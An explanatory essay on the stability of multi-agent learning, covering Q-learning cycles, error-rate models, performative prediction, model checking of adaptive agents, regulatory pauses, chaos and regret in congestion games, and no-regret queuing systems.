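Slower learning can fail on a road network too. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) describes Q-learning agents that never stop experimenting. Their behaviour went through short cycles at a learning rate of 0.7 and long ones at 0.01. The cycles come from a delay inside the learner. A Q-learning agent updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken, so its estimates for the other actions go out of date. Lowering the learning rate doesn't refresh them. The bridge drivers avoid this because they hear about both bridges every day.

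Changing how agents use late information is sometimes better than slowing them down. Hogg and Huberman's reward mechanism stabilizes a system by spreading agents across different delays. Prediction can also help. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, prove that even a one-step delay weakens optimistic learning, and that giving the prediction a weight greater than the delay restores convergence in networks of zero-sum games.

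### How often a learner is wrong

The bridge model follows traffic, but one can also follow a single agent and ask how often it takes the wrong action. Vidal and Durfee (2003), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, count an action as right if it is the best response to what all the other agents are currently doing. An agent's error $e$ is the probability that it acts wrongly in a situation drawn at random. Their framework, called CLRI after four of its terms, describes how this error changes:

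- The change rate $c$ is the probability that an agent replaces a wrong action with a different one.
- The learning rate $l$ is the probability that it replaces a wrong action with the right one. (This is not the step size that "learning rate" means elsewhere.)
- The retention rate $r$ is the probability that it keeps a right action.
- The impact $I_{ji}$ is the probability that a change by agent $j$ alters the right action for agent $i$.

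A further quantity, the volatility $v$, is the probability that the right action changes from one round to the next for any reason. For an agent with $A$ possible actions, the expected error in the next round is

$$e_{t+1} = 1 - r + v\,\frac{Ar-1}{A-1} + e_t\left(r - l + v\,\frac{A(l-r)+l-c}{A-1}\right)$$

In one of Vidal and Durfee's cases, an agent has 20 actions and never abandons a right one, so $r = 1$. It always changes a wrong action, so $c = 1$, and it finds the right one 30 per cent of the time, so $l = 0.3$. The right action changes with probability 0.2 a round. Putting in these numbers gives

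$$e_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.545\,e_t$$

The agent's error starts at 0.95, the error from picking at random among 20 actions. It falls to 0.72, then 0.59, then 0.52, and levels off at 0.44. Without volatility it would have fallen to zero.

The equation also covers a fixed agent, for which $c$ and $l$ are zero and $r$ is 1. With the same volatility, its error gradually rises to 0.95, even if it starts out always right. The learner is wrong only 44 per cent of the time, which supports the case that learning absorbs change.

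However, it assumes that volatility stays at 0.2 however the agents behave. In a group of learners, volatility comes partly from the learners themselves:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_{j \ne i}\Big(1 - I_{ji}\big[c_j e_j + (1-r_j)(1-e_j)\big]\Big)$$

The square brackets contain the probability that agent $j$ changes its action. If $n$ identical agents never abandon a right action and are nearly always right, $v$ is approximately $(n-1)Ice$. Putting this into the error equation shows that small errors die out only if

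$$(n-1)\,I\,c < l$$

As with $k$, adding learners or increasing their influence on one another eventually violates the condition. But the effect of learning speed depends on the ratio $l/c$, the share of an agent's changes that are correct, because an agent that learns faster has a higher $c$ and usually a higher $l$.

Vidal and Durfee's test market suggests that when a seller adjusts faster, a smaller share of its changes are right. Two sellers used reinforcement learning to choose among 20 prices, and a buyer always took the cheaper offer. When one seller's step size was 0.1, Vidal and Durfee matched the results by setting both its change rate and its learning rate to 0.005. When the step size was 0.3, they needed a change rate of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.04. The faster seller changed its price far more often, but only about one change in ten was right. The fitted rates are rough because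 Vidal and Durfee adjusted them until the theoretical curves resembled the observed ones.

They also describe a game in which mixing learners with fixed agents is the best arrangement. Two agents try to choose the same action. If they start with different actions and each always copies the other's last one, they swap actions forever and never match. If one keeps its action, the other matches it in the next round. An agent facing a fast learner in this game therefore helps most by keeping its action the same.

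The framework is simpler than most real systems. It treats every wrong action as equally wrong, so a seller who misses the best price by a penny counts the same as one who misses it by a pound. The general equation also assumes that whether one agent is right doesn't depend on whether another is. This is false in the matching game, so Vidal and Durfee had to derive a separate equation for it.

### Predicting an outcome that depends on the predictions

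Learners that make forecasts can disturb one another without interacting directly, because people act on forecasts and change the outcome. If enough drivers hear that a road will be congested, they avoid it and the forecast turns out wrong. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several agents that predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading.

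Each agent $i$ has a model with weights $\theta^i$, and an influence $\lambda_i$, which for a hedge fund might be its capital. Given the observed features $x$, the outcome is

$$y = \Big(\theta^0 - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta^i\Big)\cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The minus sign means the models push the outcome away from what they predict. After each round, every agent adjusts its weights using a form of the multiplicative weights update to reduce its squared error.

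Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given set of influences, the agents settle if their learning rates are small enough, under some technical conditions. The point where they settle also has the lowest total error. But they also prove that the system becomes chaotic at any fixed learning rate, however small, once the total influence $L = \sum_i \lambda_i$ is large enough.

Their simulation has two features, and each agent splits its weight between them. If all the agents start alike, the weight $p$ on the first feature follows

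$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{20\eta(1+L)(p_t-0.7)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The resting point is 0.7, and close to it the agents' combined response is $k = 4.2\,\eta\,(1+L)$. At a learning rate of 0.05, eight agents with an influence of 1 each have a $k$ of 1.89 and can settle. A ninth raises it to 2.1 and they cannot. Piliouras and Yu ran the case of $L = 14$, where $k$ is 3.15, and found chaos in both the weights and the errors. Cutting the learning rate to 0.03 would bring $k$ back below 2.

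The proof of the chaos theorem starts all the agents with the same model and the same learning rate, so they behave like one large agent. A single agent with enough influence would also become chaotic, so the theorem shows less about the effect of the number of agents than it may seem to. Agents with varied models might be steadier, as in Hogg and Huberman's work. A market in which many funds rent the same forecasting model would be closer to the theorem's assumptions.

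Whether forecasting helps the agents that do it seems to depend on how many of them there are. *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms* (Rupprecht and Vural, 2016) simulates 5,000 agents that feed on a resource spread over a square. Ordinary agents move in the direction in which the resource increases most steeply. Predictive agents predict how consumption by all the agents will change the resource, then head for places that will soon be rich in it. They first calculate what would happen if everyone followed the ordinary rule, then use the result to revise their own plans several times.

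When only a few agents were predictive, they did better than the ordinary ones, and looking further ahead helped them. They could tell which of the smaller food patches the crowd would ignore and go there. But their advantage disappeared once they made up roughly a third of the population, at about 1,850 agents, or about 1,650 if they looked further ahead. When all the agents were predictive, looking further ahead reduced how much they ate.

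The predictors failed because they all expected the smaller patches to be empty and crowded into them, then all chose somewhere else at the next revision. Adding random noise to their movements did not break up these synchronised mistakes and made small groups of predictors do worse. According to *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, the large number of ordinary agents makes the future predictable for a minority of predictors.

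Rupprecht and Vural's predictors are technically fixed agents, because they follow the same forecasting rule throughout. Their advantage is also small. In two sample runs with 500 predictors, they obtained about 0.5 and 1 per cent more food. The simulation is still a useful warning about trials of adaptive agents. If a company tests a few forecasting agents among thousands of simpler ones, good results may not last once most of the others forecast too.

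### How many others each agent affects

Sanders and colleagues found that learning becomes less stable as players join a game, but in their games every player affected every other. Adding a player therefore both made the system larger and exposed each existing player to one more influence. In *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) separate the two effects by placing agents on a network where each plays only against its neighbours.

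Their agents use a form of Q-learning that turns scores into choices the same way Sanders and colleagues' players do, with an exploration rate $T$ in place of $1/\beta$. Raising $T$ makes choices more random, which has much the same effect as lowering $k$.

They calculated when learning becomes unstable, on average over randomly generated games with a very large number of actions. The condition they found depends on the number of neighbours each agent has, but not on the total number of agents. They then compared a ring, where every agent has two neighbours, with a fully connected network. With 50 agents playing a version of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for the ring to settle, while the fully connected network needed a much higher rate. In random games, adding agents raised the exploration rate needed in the fully connected network but not in the ring.

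This agrees with the CLRI condition, in which $(n-1)I$ is the total impact of all the other agents on one agent. On a ring, only two agents contribute to that total, however large $n$ is. In *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange*, a ring likewise had a higher guaranteed limit on the learning rate than the three other networks tested, especially with many agents.

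The degree of competition also affected how much exploration the games needed to settle. Games close to zero-sum needed little, and games with unrelated payoffs needed more. So intense competition is not the worst case for stability, at least in this family of games.

Exploring more to keep learning stable also makes agents choose worse actions more often. If one of two actions scores a point higher than the other, an agent with $T = 0.3$ chooses it about 97 per cent of the time, but an agent with $T = 3$ chooses it only 58 per cent of the time. Limiting the number of neighbours avoids this problem, but it isn't always possible. Warehouse robots mostly get in the way of nearby robots, whereas a seller in a single market affects every other seller.

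### Checking changes before they take effect

Keeping $k$ low does not guarantee that agents will learn acceptable behaviour, so a designer may also want to rule out certain actions whatever the agents learn. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) proposes a way to do this for agents whose plans are finite-state automata. Such a plan has a limited number of states, a set of actions allowed in each state, and rules for moving between states.

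Before the agents start work, a program called a model checker searches every state that their combined plans can reach and tests whether a required property, such as Gordon's example "Never delete a user's file", always holds. Whenever an agent changes its plan, the checker tests the property again. If the new plan fails, the checker returns an example of the failure, which helps the agent choose a different change or repair the plan. Gordon leaves the method of repair to future work.

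The main drawback is the time that checking takes. Gordon's running example has two planetary rovers with two states each and a lander with three, which gives 12 combinations to check. Twenty agents with three states each would have about 3.5 billion. The time grows exponentially with the number of agents. While an agent waits for approval, it keeps using its old plan, perhaps during the emergency that prompted the change.

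Gordon reduces the wait in two ways. Some types of change provably preserve certain properties, so the agent can make them without another check. For example, if no sequence of actions allowed by the old plan deletes a file, a change that only removes options can't introduce one that does. For other types of change, Gordon's algorithms recheck only the parts of the plan that the change affects. In the best case, this was about half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

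Both methods have drawbacks. An agent that makes only pre-approved changes responds immediately, but it may be unable to make the change that a new situation requires. Neither method protects against a danger that nobody thought to write down as a property. Checking therefore requires designers to anticipate dangers, and they turned to learning because they could not anticipate everything. Someone still has to list what agents must never do, though that is probably easier than listing everything they should do.

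### Caps, staggered updates and pauses

Regulators could instead limit the process of change. For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest rules to cap the size and frequency of learning updates, control whether agents update at the same time, or restrict how many agents may interact. They also suggest forcing agents to pause, or to return to earlier strategies, when the system's behaviour crosses a set threshold. They cite the halt in trading during the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for a pause.

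These proposals are untested, but the two-bridge model gives a rough idea of each one's likely effects and drawbacks.

Capping the size of changes limits the swings but doesn't necessarily end them. If no more than 20 of the 1,000 learners with $k = 2.5$ and current information can change bridge each morning, they end up with 11 too many on the north bridge one day and 9 too few the next, instead of swinging ever more widely. But the cap slows adjustment when a large change is needed. After the south bridge is damaged, moving 200 drivers takes ten mornings, and each driver loses about 19 minutes in total compared with the new balance. If all 200 had moved after the first morning, each driver would have lost 5 minutes.

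Staggered updates reduce $k$ itself. If the 1,000 learners form five groups and each group may reconsider only every fifth morning, $k$ falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and the system settles. Some drivers then have to stay on a slow bridge for several days until their turn. The system as a whole is delayed only modestly, because it removes more than 90 per cent of an imbalance in four mornings when $k$ is 0.5, compared with 22 mornings when $k$ is 0.1. Restricting the number of learners also lowers $k$, but drivers who are left out cannot adapt at all.

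A pause works best when old information is the problem. If drivers with $k = 1.5$ react every morning to day-old counts, traffic swings more and more widely. If they react only every second morning, traffic stays the same long enough for the old counts to be correct again. The excess then goes from 16 to −8 to 4 and dies away, half as fast as it would if the same drivers reacted every morning to current counts.

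Less frequent updates can also prevent agents from coordinating in time. Vidal and Durfee discuss an experiment by Shoham and Tennenholtz in which 100 agents met in random pairs and tried to settle on a shared convention. The longer the agents waited between updates, the fewer trials reached a convention within 1,600 rounds.

Returning to an earlier strategy is the riskiest of these measures during a lasting disturbance. It undoes a harmful change quickly, but it also discards whatever the agents have learned about the new conditions. If the city sent everyone back to their old routes while the south bridge was still damaged, the average crossing would go back up to 45 minutes.

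All of these rules require some authority over the agents, which nobody has in an open market or on the internet. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, put the limit on the resources instead. In their simulations, 20 programs send jobs to whichever of two servers seems less busy, using information that may be out of date. Each server rejects some requests at random, and rejects more when it is busier. A rejected program tries the other server.

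In one version, a server's value to its users fell sharply as it filled up. A long information delay cut the average quality of service from 9.6 to 7.6, and random rejections brought it back to 9.6. But the servers rejected about two thirds of requests, and the programs completed 300 jobs in the time they had previously needed for 331. Without a delay, the rejections slowed the system and barely improved quality.

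Klein and colleagues therefore had each server monitor its own load and reject requests only when it detected regular swings. Each server also compared its load with the other's, to avoid mistaking a general rise in demand for a swing. Both loads move together when demand changes, but one rises as the other falls when delayed information causes the swings. With this selective rejection, the programs completed 327 jobs when there was no delay, but still only 305, at an average quality of 9.3, when the delay was long.

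## Whether good averages are enough

Roughgarden's guarantee limits how badly low-regret learners can do on average, while the results on cycles and chaos concern how learners behave from day to day. Both can hold for the same drivers, so part of the disagreement is about whether average performance or day-to-day behavior matters.

The most sustained argument against relying on averages is *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, which Georgios Piliouras, Ian Gemp, Siqi Liu and Luke Marris published in July 2026. They argue that learners move away from the equilibria used to bound total cost, that low regret can coexist with chaos, and that responsive learners can make a steady road network oscillate.

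### Bad equilibria that learners leave

The limit of 5/2 for affine congestion games cannot be lowered, as an example by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias shows. Three agents share six roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of agents using it. Each agent can take a short route of two roads or a long route of three. If all take their short routes, they share no roads and each has a delay of 2. If all take their long routes, each has a delay of 5, because two of its three roads have a second user. An agent that switched alone to its short route would share one road with both other agents and the other road with one of them, so its delay would still be 5. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, with 5/2 times the lowest possible total delay.

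But the long route matches the short one only if both other agents are certain to take their long routes. If there is any chance that one of them won't, the short route is better, so learners who give every route some probability move away from the bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove this for continuous-time learning that always lowers the game's potential, a function that tracks what each agent gains by switching routes. They prove similar results for other games that theorists designed to reach the limit exactly.

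This part of the critique favors learning, since the limit still holds and is just too pessimistic for these games. The next objection from Piliouras and colleagues is a bigger problem for the guarantee. The proof of 5/2 assumes that the fixed part $b$ of the cost $ax + b$ is never negative. They describe a machine that needs 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each further one, because it has to cool down in between. With $x$ tasks the cost is $2x - 1$, which is positive whenever anyone uses the machine, but $b$ is $-1$, so the proof no longer applies. If such costs are allowed, even games with two agents can have equilibria that are arbitrarily many times worse than the best arrangement. The underlying problem is that subtracting a constant from every cost changes the ratio but not what the learners do.

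### When everyone switches at once

Suppose traffic on the two undamaged bridges alternates. One morning 900 drivers take the north bridge and 300 take the other, and the next morning the numbers swap. Over a month, each bridge averages 600 drivers a day, as at equilibrium, and its daily crossing time averages 30 minutes. But 900 of the 1,200 drivers are on the crowded bridge each morning, so the average driver takes 37.5 minutes.

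Chotibut and colleagues prove that in their two-route model with linear costs, the average traffic on each route matches the equilibrium even when behaviour is chaotic. They also prove that average regret is proportional to the mean squared distance from equilibrium. For the undamaged bridges, with $x$ as the north bridge's share of the traffic, the regret in minutes is

$$\bar{R} = 120\;\overline{\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

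where the bar denotes an average over mornings. This gives 7.5 minutes for the alternating drivers, which is all the time they lose. Drivers who swing for ever in this model are therefore not no-regret learners.

The losses are larger when travel time rises steeply with traffic. Suppose two identical routes each take time $x^p$, where $x$ is now the share of traffic on that route. If drivers split evenly, every trip takes $(1/2)^p$. If they all take the same route and switch together every day, every trip takes 1, which is $2^p$ times as long. That is twice as long for $p = 1$ and 16 times as long for $p = 4$. Drivers who split evenly and never switched would avoid the whole loss.

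A driver who kept to one route would find it full on half the days and empty on the others, for an average cost of 1/2. Every driver's regret is therefore 1/2 per round, whatever $p$ is. Because this regret never shrinks, the example does not meet the premise of Roughgarden's guarantee and so does not contradict it. The smoothness inequality still holds for $p = 4$ if the regret term is kept, but it only limits the average cost to about 1.2, and no driver's cost can exceed 1 anyway.

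Piliouras and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights update can produce this kind of switching when the drivers are so numerous that no single one matters, the routes are identical, and everyone keeps the same fixed learning rate. When the split is slightly uneven, the drivers move $k$ times the imbalance in one round. If $k$ is above 2, almost every starting split leads to a two-day cycle between mirror-image splits. The cost ratio approaches $2^p$ only as the learning rate or the traffic grows without bound, but for $p = 4$ it is already about 14 as soon as $k$ passes 2.

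This cycle is regular, although they call it chaotic in places. Chaos needs unequal routes. Chotibut and colleagues prove that, with linear costs, it appears whenever the equilibrium split is uneven and demand is high enough. Piliouras and colleagues add an example with gradient steps. One route always costs 2/3. The other's cost rises gently until it carries 70 per cent of the traffic and steeply after that, and the two routes cost the same when it carries 74 per cent. The share on this second route can go from 10 to 70 to 90 per cent over three days and then return to 10. Both routes cost 2/3 on average over those days, so a driver who compares the averages sees nothing wrong, but drivers pay 0.84 on average.

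Li and Yorke proved that if a model with one variable has a three-day cycle, it also has infinitely many irregular paths, which keep approaching one another and separating again. Their theorem does not imply that a typical starting point leads to such a path.

The objection that Piliouras and colleagues raise against other people's ratios also applies to the factor of 16. If each route takes one extra unit of time, however empty it is, the drivers switch exactly as before but the ratio falls from 16 to about 1.9. Real roads take time to drive even when empty, so $2^p$ is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

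### Disturbances too large to recover from

A more worrying result for resilience comes from following the same drivers just below the threshold. For $p = 4$ their rule is

$$\frac{x_{n+1}}{1-x_{n+1}} = \frac{x_n}{1-x_n}\; e^{-4k\left(x_n^4-(1-x_n)^4\right)}$$

With $k = 1.75$, the even split is stable, so the drivers return to it after a small push. The table shows the percentage of traffic on the first route after two larger pushes.

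| | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller push | 70 | 32 | 67 | 35 | 63 | 40 | 50 |
| Larger push | 80 | 19 | 83 | 15 | 87 | 11 | 94 and 6 in turn |

The larger push makes the drivers swing back and forth permanently, at more than eleven times the cost of the even split. Testing the system with only small disturbances would not reveal this problem.

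With linear costs, drivers who follow the plain rule below the threshold return to equilibrium from any split that uses both routes. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, found that this can fail if the drivers also remember the risk of a rare accident on one route. For some settings of memory and learning rate, a stable equilibrium exists alongside cycles and chaos, and the starting point determines which of them the drivers reach. The average traffic converges to the equilibrium in every case, so it doesn't reveal the cycles or chaos.

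### Low regret without a steady state

In the examples so far, the drivers' regret persists. In zero-sum games such as matching pennies, regret can vanish while the players' strategies keep cycling. Chotibut and colleagues note that it vanishes even when players take gradient steps of a fixed size, which move them ever further from equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues use a stricter measure called swap regret. It compares a driver's record with the result of always taking one bridge, and also with the result of replacing every north crossing with a south one and every south crossing with a north one. They construct a game for six agents with two actions each, in which total swap regret stays below a fixed amount forever and the average policies converge to an equilibrium, but day-to-day behaviour is chaotic.

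The theorem requires continuous time and an exactly symmetric start, with the agents in three matched pairs. When Piliouras and colleagues started the pairs about one part in 100,000 apart, the chaos broke down, but the agents still didn't all settle. Four of them ended up always taking the same action, while the other two went round in a cycle that depended on tiny differences at the start.

Low regret does not guarantee sensible choices. Piliouras and colleagues also prove that in some linear congestion games, agents can have vanishing regret even though each of them, in every round, picks an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other agents do. This happens only if an adversary picks the learning algorithms, so the result shows a gap in the definition of regret more than a likely failure.

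For roads there is a much more reassuring theorem. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in *Routing Without Regret*, consider any mixture of learning methods, as long as regret is low and no single driver affects the traffic. They prove that on most days traffic is close to equilibrium, in the sense that the average driver could save very little by switching. If costs run from 0 to 1, the share of days on which this may fail is at most

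$$m\,(s\,\varepsilon)^{1/4}$$

where $m$ is the number of roads, $s$ is the steepest slope of any road's cost, and $\varepsilon$ is the average regret per round.

The fourth root makes this limit weak in practice. To keep bad days below 10 per cent on the two bridges, average regret would have to be about two hundredths of a second. The formula from Chotibut and colleagues' model is far more useful for the bridges. If regret averages one minute, the typical swing around 600 drivers is at most about 110.

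The slope matters because low regret doesn't guarantee steady traffic when roads jam suddenly. Blum and colleagues give an example with two roads. One has no delay until it carries more than a third of the traffic, and the other has none until it carries more than two thirds. Past those points, the delay jumps to 1. A split of exactly one third to two thirds therefore delays nobody. If the drivers instead alternate between overloading one road and overloading the other, each road is jammed on half the days. Their average delay is about 1/2, the same as for anyone who kept to a single road. The drivers then have almost no regret, even though at least a third of them are stuck every day.

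### Slower learners

Defenders of learning reply that these problems come from learning rates that are too high. Metaxas and Sapsis cite several proofs that congestion games converge when the rate is small enough. However, whether a rate is small enough depends on the units of travel time. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) points out that multiplying all travel times by a constant and dividing the step size by it leaves every learning trajectory unchanged. A rate that is safe when drivers count in minutes may therefore be far too high when they count in seconds.

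A small change to the learning rule can also help. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two versions of the multiplicative weights rule that textbooks often treat as interchangeable. After an action costs $C$, one version multiplies its probability by $(1-\epsilon)^C$, the other by $1-\epsilon C$. They proved that the second version converges to an equilibrium in every congestion game with a finite number of agents, from any start that gives every action some probability. This holds even if the agents have different learning rates, as long as $1-\epsilon C$ stays positive for every cost an agent could face.

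In their example, two agents choose between two identical routes, and $\epsilon$ is just below 1. If both start by choosing the first route 60 per cent of the time, the second version brings them almost exactly to 50 per cent in one round. Under the first version, they end up swinging together between about 15 and 85 per cent.

Piliouras, who co-wrote this theorem, also co-wrote the 2026 critique, which objects that stable learners respond slowly. To keep $1-\epsilon C$ positive, agents must set their learning rates for the worst congestion that could occur, which may be far worse than anything they normally meet. On two identical routes with cost $x^p$, the fastest permitted rate corrects $p/(2^p-1)$ of a small imbalance per round. That is all of it for $p = 1$, about 27 per cent for $p = 4$, and about 1 per cent for $p = 10$. The objection therefore matters little when costs are linear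 and a great deal when they are steep.

The usual version of the rule has a faster rate, at which $k = 1$ and a small imbalance disappears in one round. Piliouras and colleagues accept that this rate exists but doubt that separate agents could find it, because it depends on the total traffic and on how steeply costs rise. The rate also leaves little room for error. With $p = 4$, 15 per cent more traffic raises $k$ from 1 to 1.75, where the effect of the larger push in the table becomes permanent. With 19 per cent more traffic, even the smallest push has a permanent effect.

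Agents may also not want to learn slowly. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) argues that designers choose small learning rates for the good of the whole system, while selfish agents care about short-term rewards and so prefer to adapt faster. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what agents do.

Agents that tune their own learning rates can still behave chaotically. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) models drivers who choose between two routes and set their learning rates using a running average of the difference in travel time. The drivers learn faster when the average is near zero, in order to explore, and more slowly when one route looks better. Chaos persists if the rates are high enough and never shrink to zero. The average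 is a poor signal because it tends to zero even while traffic swings wildly, which encourages the drivers to keep learning fast. A rate that fell whenever traffic varied a lot from day to day might work better, but the theorem doesn't cover that. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that memory loss can prevent chaos.

Drivers could also shrink the rate steadily, for instance to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on day $n$, which makes regret vanish. Chotibut and colleagues object that this can take impractically long. On the two undamaged bridges, the standard bound guarantees an average regret below one minute only after about 2,600 mornings, or seven years. The drivers would probably do better than the bound, since their rate falls below the threshold for instability after about 240 mornings. Chotibut and colleagues also show that growing demand can keep the system chaotic forever. But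 demand would have to double every time the number of days quadrupled, and no real road could sustain that growth.

A more practical drawback is that such a learner adapts more slowly the longer it runs, whether or not conditions have changed. After a year of updating every second on the same two routes, a program following this schedule would correct only about half a per cent of an imbalance per update. Slow settling is also a problem in simulations of real networks. Chotibut and colleagues cite work by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights update and a related method failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules.

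### What the system can tolerate

A good average is enough when good periods can make up for bad ones, as they usually can for bulk data. A backup program that sends 2 gigabytes one minute and nothing the next finishes at almost the same time as one that sends 1 gigabyte every minute, because the data can sit in storage until it is sent. A video call needs a steady rate as well as a good average, because its data has to arrive on time.

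A good average is not enough for grid voltage. If the supply is 20 per cent too high for half the day and 20 per cent too low for the other half, the average is right, but equipment may fail during the first half and stop working properly during the second. Protective switches may also disconnect part of the network, which shifts the load elsewhere and can cause further failures. Even Blum and colleagues' theorem is too weak here, because it allows a small share of bad days and does not guarantee that the system stays within safe limits on those days.

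Road traffic falls in between. Most commuters can put up with an occasional slow morning, but an ambulance can't make up lost time on the next trip. For such systems, Piliouras and colleagues recommend studying the long-run pattern of behaviour instead of its average. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach to the two-route model. A natural invariant measure gives the long-run share of days on which traffic falls in each range. A road authority could use it to estimate how many mornings a year a bridge will be overloaded, even if nobody can predict which mornings.

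## How the rules of a shared queue change the answer

The performance guarantees for no-regret learners apply to the bridges, where Monday's traffic has cleared by Tuesday morning, but not to computer networks. A router has to resend any packet (a small unit of data) that it fails to deliver, so failures in one second add to the traffic in the next. If this continues, the backlog can grow without limit.

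Another disagreement is over whether a system's robustness comes from its learners or from the rules they learn under. Queues of this kind help with this question because theorists have changed each factor while keeping the other the same.

### Queues, servers and returning packets

Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, model $n$ queues that share $m$ servers. Each time step has four stages:

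1. Queue $i$ receives a new packet with probability $\lambda_i$, its arrival rate.
2. Every queue that holds a packet sends its oldest one to a server of its choice.
3. Each server picks the oldest packet it has received and processes it with probability $\mu_j$, its success rate.
4. All the other packets return to their queues. Each queue finds out only whether its own packet got through.

The queues are the agents. Each uses a no-regret method to choose servers for its own packets, without information about the rates or the other queues' plans.

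Let $Q_t$ be the number of packets waiting at time $t$. Gaitonde and Tardos call the system strongly stable if, for every power $r \ge 0$, there is a constant $C_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_t^r] \le C_r \quad \text{at all times } t$$

For $r = 1$, this means that the average backlog stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. For higher powers, it also means that very large backlogs are rare. A server that can only just keep up with arrivals does not meet this condition. For example, if a single queue has an arrival rate of 0.5 and its only server has a success rate of 0.5, the average backlog grows with the square root of time.

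The benchmark is a central scheduler that knows every rate and tells each queue where to send its packets. Number the queues from the busiest down and the servers from the fastest down. Leaving aside some special cases with rates of exactly 0 or 1, a scheduler can make the system strongly stable if and only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mu_i > \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

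The condition is necessary because the $k$ busiest queues send at most $k$ packets in a step, so they can use at most $k$ servers at once. Gaitonde and Tardos show that it is also sufficient by constructing a random timetable. In each step, the scheduler draws a matching that sends every queue to a different server, with probabilities that let each queue clear packets faster than they arrive.

### Why double the capacity is enough

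Their main theorem is that no-regret queues are strongly stable if a central scheduler could handle slightly more than twice the arrivals. The queues must have low regret, with high probability, over every sufficiently long stretch of time.

The proof tracks old packets over a long window of time, where a packet is old if its age at the start of the window was above some threshold. Suppose $k$ queues still hold old packets at the end of the window, where $k$ is no more than the number of servers. Let $S$ be the number of packets that the $k$ fastest servers could have processed during the window if they had never been idle.

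In $A$ of those $S$ cases, the server received an old packet. It processes the oldest packet first, so it cleared an old one each time. The number $N$ of old packets cleared is therefore at least $A$.

In the other $S - A$ cases, the server received no old packets, so any of the $k$ queues could have got one through by sending it there. A queue with low regret must have cleared nearly as many packets as it would have by always using that server. Matching each of the $k$ queues with one of the $k$ servers gives $N \ge S - A - R$, where $R$ is a small allowance for regret. Adding the two inequalities gives

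$$2N \ge S - R$$

Old packets therefore leave at no less than about half the combined rate of the $k$ fastest servers. By assumption, even half that rate exceeds the total arrival rate at any $k$ queues, so the old backlog shrinks. Gaitonde and Tardos repeat the argument for every age threshold and combine the results into one measure of how old the backlog is. This measure tends to fall whenever it is large, and a theorem by Pemantle and Rosenthal shows that this tendency keeps the backlog bounded.

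The drift doesn't depend on how the backlog arose, so if a server fails for an hour and then returns, the queues will work it off, provided that their regret is low after the repair. The limits on average cost don't guarantee this resilience. But the guarantee gives no practical estimate of how long recovery takes, and a bounded backlog may still be enormous.

Fu, Hu and Lin (2022) prove in *Stability of Decentralized Queueing Networks Beyond Complete Bipartite Cases* that the factor of 2 also suffices when each queue can reach only some of the servers.

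### Why less than double can fail

Suppose there are ten queues, each receiving a new packet in 11 per cent of steps. One server always succeeds, and nine others succeed 9 per cent of the time. If all ten queues always use the perfect server, each gets a packet through in about 10 per cent of steps. No queue would have done better at a slow server, so none has regret. But an average of 1.1 packets arrive per step and only one leaves, so the backlog grows by about 100 packets every thousand steps.

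The servers' combined capacity here is 1.81 packets a step, about 1.65 times the arrival rate. In Gaitonde and Tardos's general version, $n$ queues each have an arrival rate of $(n+1)/n^2$, and $n-1$ slow servers each have a success rate of $(n-1)/n^2$. As $n$ grows, the ratio of capacity to arrivals approaches 2 and the system still fails, so no factor below 2 is safe for every system.

A rota would fix the ten-queue example. If each queue moves to the next server at every step, it spends a tenth of its time at the perfect server and gets through in 18.1 per cent of steps, well above the 11 per cent it needs. The rota is a fixed policy, but the failing queues also follow a fixed policy, and they have no regret even though they never change server.

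### When servers choose at random

Changing one rule, so that each server picks at random among the packets it receives, is disastrous in a system that Gaitonde and Tardos construct. With a million queues, the rates are as follows.

| | Number | Rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Busy queue | 1 | 0.02 arrivals |
| Light queues | 999,999 | 0.0001 arrivals each |
| Fast server | 1 | 0.5 success |
| Slow servers | 999,999 | 0.0099 success each |

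In almost every step, the busy queue and 49 light queues send packets to the fast server. Each of the 50 gets through with probability 0.01, slightly better than the 0.0099 at a slow server. The other light queues that hold packets each have a slow server to themselves. If one of them switched to the fast server, it would be one of 51 there and its chance would drop to about 0.0098. No queue can gain by switching, so every step is an equilibrium and regret stays low. But the busy queue receives packets about twice as fast as it clears them, so its backlog grows forever.

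A central scheduler could handle almost 25 times as many arrivals as this system receives. The same construction fails with eight million queues, even though a scheduler could then handle almost 50 times as many as arrive. The spare capacity grows with the cube root of the number of queues, but this growth doesn't prevent the failure.

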